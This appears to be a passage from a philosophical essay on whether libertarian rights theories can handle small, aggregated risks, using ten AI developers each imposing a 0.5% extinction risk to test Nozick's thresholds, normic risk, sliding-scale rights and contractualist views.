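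But a founder may sell because he wants to retire, and investors may sell because they need money. These honest sales leave the neighbours in the same danger as evasive ones. The reply would also let people stop ten companies that a cunning owner had split up, but not ten identical companies that different people had founded. Nozick thinks that history determines who owns what, since in his view a person owns whatever he acquired by just steps, but it is much harder to believe that a company's history determines how much danger its neighbours must accept.

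One could also hold the seller responsible for what the buyers do. Nozick allows that a commander can bring about a harm even though soldiers must first obey his orders. A seller whose contracts force the buyers to continue the projects is like the commander. Ordinary buyers, though, decide for themselves whether to continue. Nozick seems to think such decisions matter, since he denies that a country may attack another merely for building up its arms when any harm depends on what the other country later decides to do. Even if the seller is to blame, punishing him would not reduce the risk, because he no longer controls the projects. To reduce it, people would have to stop some of the buyers, and each buyer's risk is below the threshold.

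A better argument is that nobody can transfer a right he does not have. The company had a right to run any two of its projects, but not all ten, so perhaps it could pass on permission for only two, and the other eight buyers are not allowed to use the machines they bought. The buyers do not need the company's permission, however, because under the threshold view everyone is already free to impose a risk below 1%. They need only the machines. The argument would succeed if permission to impose risk were scarce, so that people could own it and use it up. But somebody would then have to decide how much of it there was, which is the feature Nozick regretted in Dales's proposal.

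The neighbours might insist that the company close eight projects before selling the others. But selling is also a way for the company to stop violating their rights, and under the theory, they have no obvious ground for demanding a different way.

Finally, Nozick could accept the result as an inconvenience of life without a state, and leave people to fix it by agreeing to limits. He describes how private enforcers of justice might do this by holding a lottery for a limited number of rights to continue, which the winners could perhaps sell. But he thinks such an agreement would probably fail, because each person would do better by staying out while the others restrained themselves.

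Suppose that nine of the ten AI companies agree to run only one project between them and share the profits. The tenth refuses and continues its own project. The total risk from the two projects is 0.9975%, so the public is safe enough, but the tenth company keeps all the profit from its project while the other nine divide the profit from theirs. If the nine run two projects instead, the tenth raises the total risk to about 1.5%. Nozick asks what could justify prohibiting the activities of someone in that position rather than anyone else's, and he offers no justification.

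Splitting up the company makes the inconvenience harder to remedy. When one company owned all ten projects, people could limit the risk without its consent. After the split, they need the agreement of several companies, each of which has a reason to refuse. People who live near a polluting factory can move away or collect damages while the bargaining continues, but neither would help against a risk of extinction.

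Of these replies, only accepting the result fits both principles and also covers honest sales, but it leaves people with no right to stop the 4.9% risk. Rabinowitz points out that Nozick himself seems to relax both principles when he discusses Locke's condition on property, that those who claim natural resources must leave enough for others. If many people's independent acts together violate this condition, Nozick appears willing to accept a remedy that only a central authority could enforce. He would then have to explain why he allows such a remedy for shortages of land or water but not for a danger of death. Rabinowitz would give up both principles for risky acts and favours rules made by democratically chosen officials.

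## Whether one small risk violates a right

The argument about the ten developers assumes that no developer's added risk, taken alone, violates anyone's right. In the running example this is true by stipulation, because each developer's 0.5% risk is below the 1% threshold. Without the stipulation, a defender of this assumption must explain why taking a one in 200 chance of killing someone does not wrong that person, without also excusing acts that plainly wrong people.

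### Nozick's cutoff

Nozick takes it for granted that some harms, such as killing, violate rights. He then asks how small the probability of such a harm must be before an act that risks it violates no right. The answer might be a single cutoff for all harms, or a cutoff that falls as the harm gets worse. He expresses the second idea through expected harm. An act violates a person's rights if

*p* × *H* ≥ *V*,

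where *p* is the probability that the act harms the person, *H* measures how bad the harm would be, and *V* is a fixed value, the same for every act.

Suppose death counts as 10,000 units of harm. A 1% threshold for death then makes *V* equal to 100 units. A developer that runs a 0.5% risk imposes an expected harm of 50 units on each person and violates nobody's rights. But by the same formula, anyone may inflict 99 units of harm with certainty, so if a broken finger counts as 50 units, people may break one another's fingers.

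One could instead set *V* at the harm done by the least serious act that violates a right. Nozick objects that the natural-rights tradition has no such minimum, since it counts even the theft of a pin as a violation. If a pin is worth one cent and a death is as bad as a loss of $10 million, the cutoff for risks of death would be one in a billion. If stealing something cheaper also violates a right, the cutoff would be even lower. Nozick finds it hard to imagine a principled way for the tradition to draw the line.

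In a note, he suggested that looking for a cutoff probability may be a mistake, because any point on a continuous scale other than 0 or 1 is almost certain to look arbitrary. A better theory might start from something other than probability, and forbid one act while permitting another with a higher expected harm. He knew of no satisfactory theory of this kind.

### If every risk counts

A cutoff of zero would not be arbitrary. If imposing any risk of death violates a right, all ten developers violate the rights of everyone alive, and anyone may stop any of them. This resolves the puzzle, but it also makes driving a car impermissible. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, imagines a driver who imposes a one in ten million risk of death on somebody he passes. A rule against every risk would forbid this too, although the developer's risk is 50,000 times as large.

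Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, notes that people have long associated Lockean theories with laissez-faire government because these theories strongly protect private property. He argues that they "present a different face" when applied to pollution. The stronger a person's right against other people's smoke, the less those people may do with their own land.

Sobel raises the same objection to the self-ownership thesis, which holds that each person owns his body and that others may not infringe that ownership even for a large gain to someone else, except perhaps in extraordinary circumstances. He imagines a pollutant that people release by driving cars, flying planes, running lawnmowers and making toasters. Its only effect is to make people itch once a year, in proportion to how much has landed on their skin, and even the worst itch is merely annoying. If the size of a harm does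 not affect how strongly ownership forbids it, justifying one puff of this pollutant takes as much social good as justifying the removal of someone's spare kidney. Sobel later calls this the conflation problem, because the theory treats very different infringements as morally alike.

If liberty is just the freedom to do whatever violates no rights, banning the pollutant would take no liberty from anyone. But Sobel thinks libertarians also expect respect for rights to leave people with many attractive options. If even small risks and harms violate rights, people could keep all their liberty in the first sense and still have few attractive options.

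Payment might reconcile small risks with individual rights. On Sobel's reading, Nozick's main answer is that people may cross one another's boundaries without consent if they pay the other person enough to be no worse off in that person's own judgment. Compensating people for small risks would then be cheap. But suppose someone like the reclusive billionaire Howard Hughes is so afraid of contaminants that no sum would satisfy him. Even slightly polluting his air would then be impermissible. Among eight billion people, some would surely refuse any price for a 0.5% risk of death, so payment would not make the ten developers' actions permissible. Nor would it make a bus company's exhaust fumes permissible if one resident felt about them as Hughes did about contaminants.

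Nozick also mentions Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, since each gains the freedom to do the same. According to Sobel, Railton replies that people impose very unequal risks on each other. This is a serious objection to using the bargain to justify pollution in general, and it also shows how AI development differs from driving. Most drivers endanger other drivers about as much as those drivers endanger them. Hardly anyone could impose a 0.5% risk of death on an AI developer's staff in return for the same risk from the developer, so the bargain gives the developer no permission. Even a driver has permission only if a bargain that people *would* make binds those who never made it.

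### If only actual harm counts

At the other end of the scale, a theory could hold that people violate rights only when they cause harm. A developer that runs a 0.5% risk then has a 99.5% chance of wronging nobody, and a company that ran all ten projects would have a 95.1% chance. This removes the odd contrast between one large company and ten small ones, because in both cases whether anyone has violated a right depends on luck. But it also implies that a reckless developer has done no wrong if its project happens to cause no harm.

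Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never finds out, so he is neither injured nor frightened. Smith argues that the act still has the usual features of a rights violation. The man's pleasure could not justify it, a bystander would have been justified in using force to prevent it, and the state would be justified in punishing the man for it.

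The trouble is greater with extinction, because the violation would not occur until it was too late for anyone to respond. A defender could allow people to use force against a *probable* future violation, but would then have to say how probable it must be, which raises Nozick's question again. *Rights and Risk* (McKerlie 1986) makes a similar point about adding a separate right against risk. If we cannot tell how risky an act must be before the right not to have one's arm broken forbids it, we will have the same trouble saying how much risk of a broken arm the separate right forbids.

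A theory could also make rights violations depend on fault. Lercher (2007), in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, defends a right against pollution that consists partly of a right against negligent, reckless or intentional risk imposition, and leaves people free to act in ways that are none of these. On this view, a careful driver wrongs nobody, while the roulette player does wrong even if the chamber is empty. Whether a developer that imposes a 0.5% risk violates rights depends on what counts as reasonable care. A developer that skipped an easy safety test would be negligent. One that took every known precaution and still imposed a 0.5% risk is harder to judge, since the most obvious remaining precaution is not to build the system. If reasonable care requires that precaution, the developer violates rights by building the system, but the theory then depends on the standard of reasonable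 care to determine how much risk is too much.

### Thresholds and normal outcomes

If a risk violates rights only above some threshold between 0 and 1, ordinary Russian roulette can violate rights while careful driving does not. Philosophers who discuss thresholds often use examples far below 1%. For the sake of argument, McCarthy counts a one in 100,000 risk of death as high and a one in a million risk as not high, and Smith tries one in 500,000. The 0.5% risk from each developer in the running example is 500 times McCarthy's high risk and 2,500 times Smith's figure. If either is the threshold, every developer violates everyone's rights, and people may stop each developer individually.

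So the premise is much less secure than the stipulated 1% makes it look. But with a lower threshold, the same puzzle arises at smaller risks. With ten developers and a threshold of one in 100,000, it arises if each developer's risk is between about one in a million and one in 100,000. Someone who believes that developers run risks of 1% or more can accept such a threshold and have no puzzle about AI, but someone who thinks the risks are a few in a million still has one.

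Many acts below a threshold can add up to a high risk, and Sobel has several other objections to thresholds. One is that if a small enough risk violates no right, then neither does a state lottery with a small chance of taking a person's organs for other people's use. Under a 1% threshold, the state could run this lottery if each person had a one in 200 chance of being chosen. A defender of thresholds might answer that the surgeon who operates after the draw is certain to harm the person chosen. But a machine could make the draw and operate on that person with no further human decision.

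A threshold also gives tiny differences great importance. If the threshold is 1%, a developer that raised its risk from 0.99% to 1% would go from wronging nobody to wronging everybody, although the first 0.99 points endangered people far more than the last 0.01. The threshold is also the same whatever the purpose of the risk, so under this view a developer may run a 0.5% risk to build a slightly more entertaining chatbot just as freely as to cure cancer. Sobel imagines an act that gives the agent a small chance of a benefit and another person twice that chance of an equally large loss. Such an act seems wrong even when both chances are tiny.

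Smith keeps a threshold but measures something other than probability. He imagines 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. A man picks one at random, aims it at somebody and fires. If each revolver has six chambers, the chance of killing the victim is one in 600,000. Yet this seems to violate the victim's rights, while making toast doesn't seem to violate a neighbour's, although it also carries a tiny risk of starting a fire that kills them.

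Smith thinks the two cases differ in whether the harm would need a special explanation. If the neighbour died, people would ask how it could have happened, and the answer would involve faulty wiring, a gas leak or a failure to raise the alarm. If the gun fired, no special explanation would be needed, because the bullet had to be somewhere. Smith therefore ranks possible worlds by how normal they are. An act carries a high "normic" risk of harm if the harm follows in some fairly normal world where the agent performs the act. According to Smith, people have a right against high normic risks, whatever the probability. This is the sort of theory Nozick hoped for in his note, since it can forbid an act while permitting another with a higher expected harm.

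Whether a developer with a 0.5% risk of causing a catastrophe violates rights under this test depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose training sometimes produces a system with dangerous aims, nobody can tell in advance when it will, and no safeguard would stop such a system. A catastrophe would then need no more explanation than a gun firing, so the developer violates everyone's rights, and would do so even if the risk were one in a million. But if a catastrophe requires several reliable safeguards to fail together for unrelated reasons, it would be abnormal, and the developer violates no rights.

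In either case, the puzzle about many developers disappears, provided each of them could cause the catastrophe alone. If a catastrophe happens in some fairly normal world, a particular developer causes it there, so that developer's own normic risk is high. The total normic risk therefore cannot be high while every developer's is low. Smith gives this argument for one act that endangers many people, and it also applies to many agents. But probability then has no bearing on whether a developer violates a right. A thousand developers, each protected by safeguards that fail together once in 200 cases, would almost certainly destroy humanity between them, and none would violate a right. Smith allows that people might also have a right against high probabilities of harm. Adding that right would correct the result for any single developer whose probability of causing a catastrophe was high, but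 it would also bring back the puzzle about many developers whose probabilities are low.

### Exceptions to self-ownership

Some self-ownership theorists start with a strict right and then make exceptions to it. Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka are left-libertarians, who combine self-ownership with the view that the value of natural resources belongs to everyone in some egalitarian way. They define full self-ownership as roughly the strongest set of rights over oneself that is compatible with everyone else having the same rights. They concede that this is very strict. Under this definition, if someone putting out a dangerous fire accidentally sends a chip of stone a hundred yards and it flicks another person's hand, they violate that person's self-ownership.

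Sobel reports that self-ownership theorists respond with four possible exceptions, which they may adopt in any combination. An act might not violate self-ownership if the chance of an incursion is very small, the harm would be trivial, nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, or the act brings enormous benefits to others.

The exceptions for trivial and unforeseeable harms do not help an AI developer, since extinction is not trivial and developers show that they foresee catastrophes by publishing plans to prevent them. The exception for small probabilities helps only if one in 200 counts as very small, and it has the same problems as other thresholds. The exception for enormous benefits might help a developer whose systems would save many lives, but if the benefits were large enough, it would excuse the developer even at a risk of 4.9%.

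Sobel finds no single exception adequate. Foreseeability affects how much we should blame the agent, but a person who sees the danger coming may still defend himself against it, which suggests that it threatens his rights. An exception for trivial harms would leave people with no right to trivial possessions such as pins. An exception for enormous benefits would not make ordinary pollution permissible, because pollution infringes the rights of so many people. Sobel also objects that the exceptions have nothing in common except the purpose of removing counterexamples.

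In his own work, Otsuka instead defines the right more narrowly. He holds that self-ownership forbids others from intentionally using a person as a means by forcing him to sacrifice life, limb or labour. (A second right protects the income people earn with their minds and bodies.) Polluters seldom use anyone in this way, because their plans would succeed just as well if the smoke touched nobody.

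In Sobel's example, an owner blows up his house to build a new one. He foresees that the blast will destroy part of a neighbour's body, but he does not need the injury for his purpose, so Otsuka's right does not protect the neighbour. Nor does it protect anyone from AI developers, unless they mean to cause a catastrophe or need one for their plans. The premise that each developer violates no right would therefore be true whether the risk was 0.5% or 50%. This removes the puzzle about small risks because large risks no longer violate the right either.

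### Elbow room

The libertarian philosopher Eric Mack thinks rights can stay strong if we draw their boundaries sensibly from the start. Rights are meant to be exercised, and people could hardly exercise any if starting a car in their own driveway or letting smoke drift from a barbecue violated the neighbours' rights. A sensible account must therefore leave "elbow room" for ordinary action. Under such an account, these minor intrusions do not cross a boundary, so nobody has to excuse them or pay compensation for them.

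A similar argument appears in a 2018 essay on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. The essay distinguishes claim-rights, which restrict what others may do to a person, from liberty rights, which leave the person free to act. Claim-rights exist to protect liberty rights, so they are wrongly defined if they make liberty impossible to exercise. They must therefore leave room for "minor, unintended, and unavoidable intrusions".

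A 0.5% risk of killing everyone meets only one of these conditions clearly. Developers presumably don't intend a catastrophe. But the risk is not minor, and people can avoid imposing it without giving up ordinary life, since almost nobody trains advanced AI systems. If a rule stopped all ten developers, their staff could still work, trade, travel and write other software. The reason for permitting driving therefore doesn't apply to the developers, and someone who accepts that reason can reject the premise without forbidding cars.

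This seems to me the best way for a strict libertarian to treat a risk as large as 0.5%, but it has two problems. First, somebody has to judge which activities people need room for. A developer might say that medical research is one of them, and that its models are now part of medical research. Sobel, following the legal scholar Barbara Fried, warns that theorists who soften self-ownership may find in it whatever rights they already favour, and the warning applies here. Second, elbow room permits each small intrusion partly because it is small. If developers ran risks no greater than a motorist's, each might be entitled to its elbow room, but enough of them could still endanger everyone.

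### A right that good reasons can outweigh

McCarthy defends what he calls the Risk Thesis, that people have a right against others imposing any risk of harm on them, however small. This would forbid nearly everything if rights were absolute, but he argues that they are not. Suppose you are away on holiday, and I suddenly need a little of a drug you own to save my life. I may take it, even though you have a right that I not do so. The sign that you had this right is that I must compensate you afterwards. Infringing a right is therefore sometimes permissible. In the terms that Sobel and others use, only an impermissible infringement *violates* the right.

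McCarthy borrows Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that infringing a right is permissible, roughly, if the good it would do sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. He measures the burden of a risk by its expected harm, so a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm burdens someone as much as a one-unit harm that is certain. A Sunday drive burdens others so little that the driver's pleasure can justify it. Speeding needs a better reason, such as an injured passenger, and exposing someone to intense radiation without consent may have no normal justification. Because the required good rises gradually with the risk, McCarthy sees no need for a line between high and low risks.

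McCarthy's theory also bears on who may stop a developer, since it allows people to use proportionate force against impermissible infringements but not against permissible ones. Someone who plans a permissible infringement should seek consent first, unless asking would be unduly onerous, as it would be with eight billion people. They also owe compensation, either a payment for the risk itself or a guarantee to pay for any harm. McCarthy prefers the guarantee in most cases because it costs less to administer and doesn't require knowing the probability of harm. A guarantee would be useless against extinction because nobody would be left to compensate, so a developer would have to pay in advance.

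Sobel recommends a similar sliding scale to self-ownership theorists, on which you may borrow someone's tennis racket without permission to save a life, but you may not take their kidney. He suggests, purely as an illustration, that an act should produce at least 20 times as much social good as the harm its infringements involve. If we add up the risks to different people, a 0.5% risk to eight billion people means 40 million expected deaths. At Sobel's ratio, a developer imposing that risk would have to produce as much good as saving 800 million lives.

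If no developer can do that, each one violates everyone's rights and the puzzle disappears. If a developer can, the puzzle may return in a new form. Suppose any one developer, working alone, would produce good worth 850 million lives, mostly through medical discoveries, which would make its risk permissible. Ten developers would make many of the same discoveries, so suppose that together they would produce good worth only a billion lives. Their total risk of 4.9% means about 390 million expected deaths, and justifying it would take good worth 7.8 billion lives, so the ten acts together are far from permissible even though each would be permissible alone.

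McCarthy asks what good "would come of" an infringement, which suggests comparing the world with and without that one act. If the other nine developers go ahead, each developer adds nearly as much risk as before but very little good. All ten then violate everyone's rights, although any one of them could continue without violating rights if the rest stopped. This makes the premise false, but only by letting other people's conduct affect whether an act is a violation, which Rabinowitz's independence principle rules out.

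Libertarians may also object that if enough social good can justify infringing a right, someone has to compare gains to some people with burdens on others. Nozick denied that one person's gain can outweigh another's sacrifice. Sobel accepts that his scale would make self-ownership weaker than it is traditionally understood to be.

Smith also objects that the theory trivializes rights. If making toast infringes the neighbours' rights, a wish for toast is enough to justify infringing them. McCarthy is not troubled by trivial infringements, and suspects that people take risks too lightly, including small risks to very large numbers of people. But his theory also has to explain why playing low-risk Russian roulette on someone is worse than making toast when the risk and the pleasure are the same. He suggests that the roulette player intends the risk, while the person making toast only foresees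 it. Smith replies with the example of a man with a broken toaster who plays low-risk roulette on a stranger because somebody has offered him toast for doing so. The man has no wish to endanger anyone, but his act is hardly better than the ordinary roulette player's. Developers who accept a risk for profit don't intend it either, and it is doubtful that this counts for much in their favour.

### McKerlie's difficulty

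McKerlie thinks that Nozick's argument about risk can be answered, but a different argument convinced him that a theory of rights cannot handle risk. He attributes this failure to the basic nature of such theories, which judge an act by the claims of each individual separately. An act that spreads a small risk over many people may therefore violate no one's claims, even though it is more dangerous than an act that violates one person's.

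His example, which McCarthy adapts, concerns two ways of disposing of chemical waste. In it, Smith can either dump a chemical in a pond, which gives his neighbour Bloggs a one in 100,000 chance of dying, or pour it into a river, which gives each of a million people a one in a million chance of dying. Using the river is far worse, because the expected number of deaths is one, compared with one hundred-thousandth for the pond. But if a risk must be at least one in 100,000 to violate a right, using the pond violates Bloggs's rights, while using the river violates nobody's.

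McCarthy answers that if every risk infringes a right, the river case involves a million infringements, which might combine into a stronger objection than Bloggs has. He admits that nobody has a complete theory of how rights combine. McKerlie mentions another possible solution in a note. The farmers in his version could transfer their farms to a single corporation, whose rights would then forbid the dumping. This reverses Rabinowitz's factory sale, since the victims merge instead of the polluters splitting up. But McKerlie thinks the dumping is objectionable even if the farms keep their separate owners, and in any case people cannot pool their lives as they can their land.

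The same difficulty affects a single AI developer. Under a 1% threshold for each person, neither a 0.5% risk to one neighbour nor a 0.5% risk to all eight billion people violates a right.

McKerlie also considers "conspiracies", his term for cases in which different people each impose a risk below the threshold on the same person, and the combined risk is high. The ten-developer example has this structure. He believes it is easier to argue for a rights infringement here than in the case of the waste. He thinks that judging the particular acts of particular people is less fundamental to rights than testing acts against the claims of individuals. If he is right, a defender of rights could consider the developers' risks together and still insist that every complaint belong to some individual.

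## Adding up risks across acts and across people

McKerlie's river case requires adding up the risks that one act imposes on many victims, while his conspiracies require adding up the risks that many agents impose on one victim. One can also add up the risks from several acts by a single agent. Individualism may rule out some of these sums but not others.

### Three sums

Adding up risks is easiest to accept when one agent performs all the acts. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, imagines a man who knows he may not shoot at Mary with a six-chamber revolver that holds four bullets. He wonders whether he may instead fire six revolvers at her, each holding one bullet. He may not, since if every bullet kills, her chance of dying falls only from 66.7% to 66.5%. He also may not use 220 guns with 200 chambers and one bullet each, because her chance of dying would be 66.8%. Each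 pull of the trigger would then carry only a 0.5% risk, but he can't defend himself by pointing out that this is below 1%.

Individualism allows this sum because it requires us to judge each agent separately, but not each act. Rabinowitz's independence principle sets aside what *other* people do independently, and here the same man fires every shot.

If 220 strangers who don't know about one another each fire one of the guns at Mary, her chance of dying is still 66.8%. With ten strangers it is 4.9%, as in the ten-developer example. Firing even one of these guns seems wrong, as Smith's cases of low-risk roulette suggest, but the arithmetic is the same for acts that seem innocent. The individualist claim about wrongdoing rules out adding these risks together, because each stranger is responsible only for his own 0.5%, but the claim that only individuals hold rights allows it, since Mary is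 an individual.

The remaining way to add up risks is across the people exposed to them. Suppose one act gives each of 200 people an independent 0.5% chance of dying. The chance that at least one of them dies is about 63%, but no single person faces a risk that high. A right against the 63% risk would have to belong to the 200 people as a group, and individualists deny that groups have rights of their own.

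### Two skiers

A well-known objection to threshold views relies on adding up risks across both one agent's acts and their victims. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) (Michael Smith, not the Smith who wrote about normic risk) direct it against absolutists, who hold that some kinds of act are wrong however much good they would do. An absolutist often can't be sure whether an act is of a forbidden kind, and may therefore adopt a threshold.

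In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney describes a case in which two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You believe you ought to kill a murderous attacker to save his victims, but you must never kill someone who threatens others innocently. You don't know whether either skier realises what he is doing.

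Suppose the limit is a 5% chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. You may then shoot either skier alone. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, so shooting both carries a 7.84% chance of killing at least one innocent person. If the 5% limit applies to the pair, you may shoot only one skier and would have to let the ten people threatened by the other die, even though shooting that skier alone would be permitted.

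It can be consistent to permit each of two acts and forbid doing both. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) gives the example of a bomb disposal expert who can make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but who will set it off by cutting both. She may cut either wire only if she leaves the other alone. The skiers are different, because shooting one has no effect on whether the other is innocent. Huemer proposes that if each of two acts is permissible whether or not you do the other, then you may do both. A threshold that applies to pairs as well as to single acts violates this principle.

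A defender of thresholds could reply that the two acts are not morally independent. Once you have imposed a 4% risk, you may impose only about 1% more. Huemer objects that this would rule out criminal courts in any large society. Suppose the limit is 1% and courts convict only people whose chance of being innocent is at most 0.001%, a stricter standard than any real court could meet. If the courts convict a million people who each have a 0.001% chance of being innocent, they will punish ten innocent people on average, and almost certainly at least one.

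### A limit for each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008. On Tenenbaum's account, they start from the claims that particular people have on an agent. If you make one promise to Jane and another to Barry, each of them has a claim against you, but there is no combined person, Jane-and-Barry, who has a further claim. Constraints on killing work the same way. Each skier can object if you shoot him without being "morally certain" that he is guilty. If 96% is certain enough, neither has a valid objection. No one faces a 7.84% chance of being killed while innocent, so no constraint attaches to the pair and you may shoot both.

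This reply also implies that criminal courts are permissible. A defendant can object to the risk of a wrongful conviction in his own trial, but not to the near certainty that the courts will wrongly convict somebody.

Tarsney reaches the same verdict about the two skiers by considering choices instead of victims. Under his principle, which he calls Minimalism, a threshold applies to each single choice but not to a pair of choices. Jackson and Smith ask what happens if you could hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney answers that you still make two choices, because you could have shot either skier alone. But if the only available shot would kill both, you face one choice with a 7.84% risk, so you must not shoot and must let twenty people die. Tarsney admits that this result is very counterintuitive.

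The two replies have different implications for an AI company with ten projects, each with an independent 0.5% risk of killing everyone. Under Minimalism, the company may run all ten if it can start each one separately, but not if a single switch starts them together. If the limit instead protects each person separately, the company may not run all ten either way, because together they expose every person to a 4.9% risk.

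Tenenbaum accepts the conclusion that Jackson and Smith consider absurd. He thinks that each act in a series can be permissible although the series is not, because carrying out a series, or adopting a policy, is itself an act. In one of his examples, a man takes his dog to an office where one colleague, he doesn't know which, is allergic to dogs. The colleague would be in danger only if the lift broke down with the three of them inside. The risk from an occasional ride is trivial. Then the man gets a job as the lift operator and rides all day with the dog. Each ride is as safe as before, but it is no longer permissible for him to bring the dog every day. If his colleague had fallen ill after one of the occasional rides, he could have called it a tragic coincidence, but he can't call it that if it happens while he is bringing the dog to work as the operator.

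A company that plans to release a new model every few months is like the lift operator. It can't defend each release by saying that one more adds little risk, because it knowingly carries out the whole series. This supports Häggström's warning about repeated releases. The argument is harder to extend to ten companies. Tenenbaum describes the general problem as one about what "I (we)" will probably do, but companies that act independently have no common policy, and none of them carries out all the releases.

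### Ten increments for one person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's reply rules out adding one person's risk to another's, but the ten-developer example doesn't require that. Each of the ten developers imposes a 0.5% risk of death on each person at risk, such as a teacher in Lima, and together these risks give her a 4.9% chance of dying. Adding them up does not combine her claim with anybody else's or trade her interests against theirs. If morality depends on what an individual is entitled to object to, she can obviously object to a 4.9% chance of being killed.

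Huemer points out that a limit on the risk to each person does not remove the conflict when two acts threaten the same person. Two independent risks just below the limit can each be permissible but together exceed it. He suggests that some may find this less troubling because two acts more often threaten different people. But if AI development endangers everyone alive, any two developers threaten the same people.

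One of Tarsney's arguments against absolutism also becomes weaker when the victim is always the same. He grants that someone may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. He then argues that a thousand people may each do this independently, with a different possible victim and a different ten to save, although the chance that at least one innocent person dies is about 99.996%. He can't think of a reasonable way to deny this step. It seems safe because no possible victim faces a risk above 1%. But if all thousand endanger the same innocent person, she is almost certain to die, and it is much less clear that each of them may go ahead.

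An individualist can therefore add up the ten increments without giving up the claim that only individuals hold rights. But the increments come from different agents. A right is a claim against somebody, and no single developer imposes a 4.9% risk on the teacher. If Jane and Barry together are not a person who can be wronged, the ten developers together do not seem to be a person who can wrong her. An individualist who rejects combined victims therefore needs a separate reason to accept combined wrongdoers.

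One could treat the developers separately but still count the others' risks towards each one's limit. Huemer objects that someone's act could then become wrong because a stranger did something risky the day before. Juries would have to demand stronger proof as other juries held more trials. Counting only an agent's own past risks also leads to strange results. A jury that normally needs to be 95% sure of guilt might need to be 99% sure if it had already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent.

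These objections are much weaker if we add up only the risks to the same person. Trials of other people do not increase a defendant's risk of wrongful conviction, so they do not affect the standard of proof. But what one developer is permitted to do to the teacher would still depend on what the other nine are doing to her.

Such dependence is familiar when one act makes another more dangerous. A nurse should not give a patient a dose of a drug if a colleague has already given it, just as the bomb expert should not cut the second wire. But independent developers do not make one another's work more dangerous. The other developers matter only because they have already brought the teacher's total risk above the limit.

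If there is a limit on the total risk to a person, somebody must decide which risks count towards it. Drivers, factories and power stations endanger her too. If all these risks count, the limit may leave room for another 0.8% risk to her but only 0.3% to a neighbour who lives beside a dangerous road. A developer who imposed the same risk on both, somewhere between those two figures, would then violate only the neighbour's right. Counting only the risks from AI avoids this, but we would need a reason to treat those risks as a group.

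A similar difficulty is that whether a risk falls below a threshold depends on how finely it is divided. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, imagines a firefighter who may ignore any outcome with a probability below 1%. Before starting a controlled burn, he could split the possibility of bad weather into many narrower ones, such as a particular change in wind speed and direction, until each fell below 1% and he could ignore them all. A company with a 4.9% risk could likewise list ten ways its system might fail, each with a probability of about 0.5%, and dismiss each one.

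Nobody would accept that excuse from the company. Rabinowitz's factory sale case raises the same question about dividing a risk among companies, but there an individualist can at least answer that companies, unlike types of failure, are agents.

Like McCarthy, Lazar avoids thresholds by weighting each possible harm in proportion to its probability. An extra half a percentage point of risk then counts the same whether the teacher's total so far is 0.5% or 4%. Huemer also prefers a view of this kind. On such a view, if each of two independent risks is worth taking for its benefits, and the benefits add up, then both together are worth taking, so the skier problem doesn't arise. Lazar admits that this way of counting is "surprisingly hard to justify". Strict rights theorists can object that Huemer's version, like McCarthy's, lets a large enough good outweigh any right.

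### Forty million expected deaths

The 40 million expected deaths from one developer's 0.5% risk are an average over a 99.5% chance that nobody dies and a 0.5% chance that everybody does. Häggström does the same calculation for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction and gets 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He gives this figure serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers and decision theorists disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses. This doubt applies less to the 40 million figure, because one in 200 is not so small a probability.

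An individualist would instead object that, as in McKerlie's river case, each person can complain on his own behalf only of the 0.5% risk to himself, not of the expected deaths. But the argument about the ten developers does not depend on the number of expected deaths, because the teacher's combined risk from all ten would still be 4.9% if she were the only person in danger.

Ignoring the number of victims has terrible results in other cases, though. Tenenbaum imagines that driving to a shop for running shoes would release a virus. At any moment exactly one person in the world is not immune to it, and it spreads so quickly that it will almost certainly reach and kill such a person within the hour. Each person's chance of being the victim is only about one in seven billion, which is surely low enough to permit an ordinary drive. But this drive is impermissible, because it is virtually certain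 to kill somebody.

Huemer gives a similar example from war. A soldier can end a just war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer choose one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile. Each city contains a million innocent civilians. If the limit is a 10% risk to any one person, the soldier may not shoot the man but may destroy the city, since each civilian has only a 10% chance of being in the one the computer chooses.

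The same could happen under a 1% limit. A machine could divide humanity into 200 groups of 40 million, choose one group at random and kill everyone in it. Each person's risk would be 0.5% and the expected number of deaths would be 40 million, the same as for one AI developer. If each person's own risk is all that matters, switching on the machine would violate nobody's right, because 0.5% is below the limit.

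Tenenbaum answers that if the harm occurs in such cases, some particular person will have been wronged, and the agent could have foreseen this. This gives a clearer reason to condemn using the machine than to condemn the developer, since using the machine is certain to produce 40 million victims, while the developer will probably produce none. An individualist could accept this answer and still hold that only individuals have rights, but would then be judging acts partly by the chance that *somebody* is wronged, which for the two skiers is again 7.84%.

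### Judging a permission

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, offers another way to take account of numbers, without aggregating. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People object to a principle individually, so several small objections do not add up to a large one. Frick defends an *ex ante* form of the theory, in which a person's objection depends on their prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed.

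Suppose a government must choose between two equally effective vaccines for a million people. One will kill about ten people and the other about five, and nobody can tell in advance who will die. Each person has a reason to prefer the second vaccine, because it halves their risk. The number of deaths matters here only because it affects each person's own prospects.

We can apply the same test to a general permission instead of a single act, such as a permission for any developer to run a 0.5% risk of killing everyone. If ten developers use it, the teacher in Lima has a 4.9% chance of dying, and if a hundred use it, her chance is about 39%. She can object to the permission on her own behalf, without combining her complaint with her neighbours' or showing that any one developer is responsible for the total.

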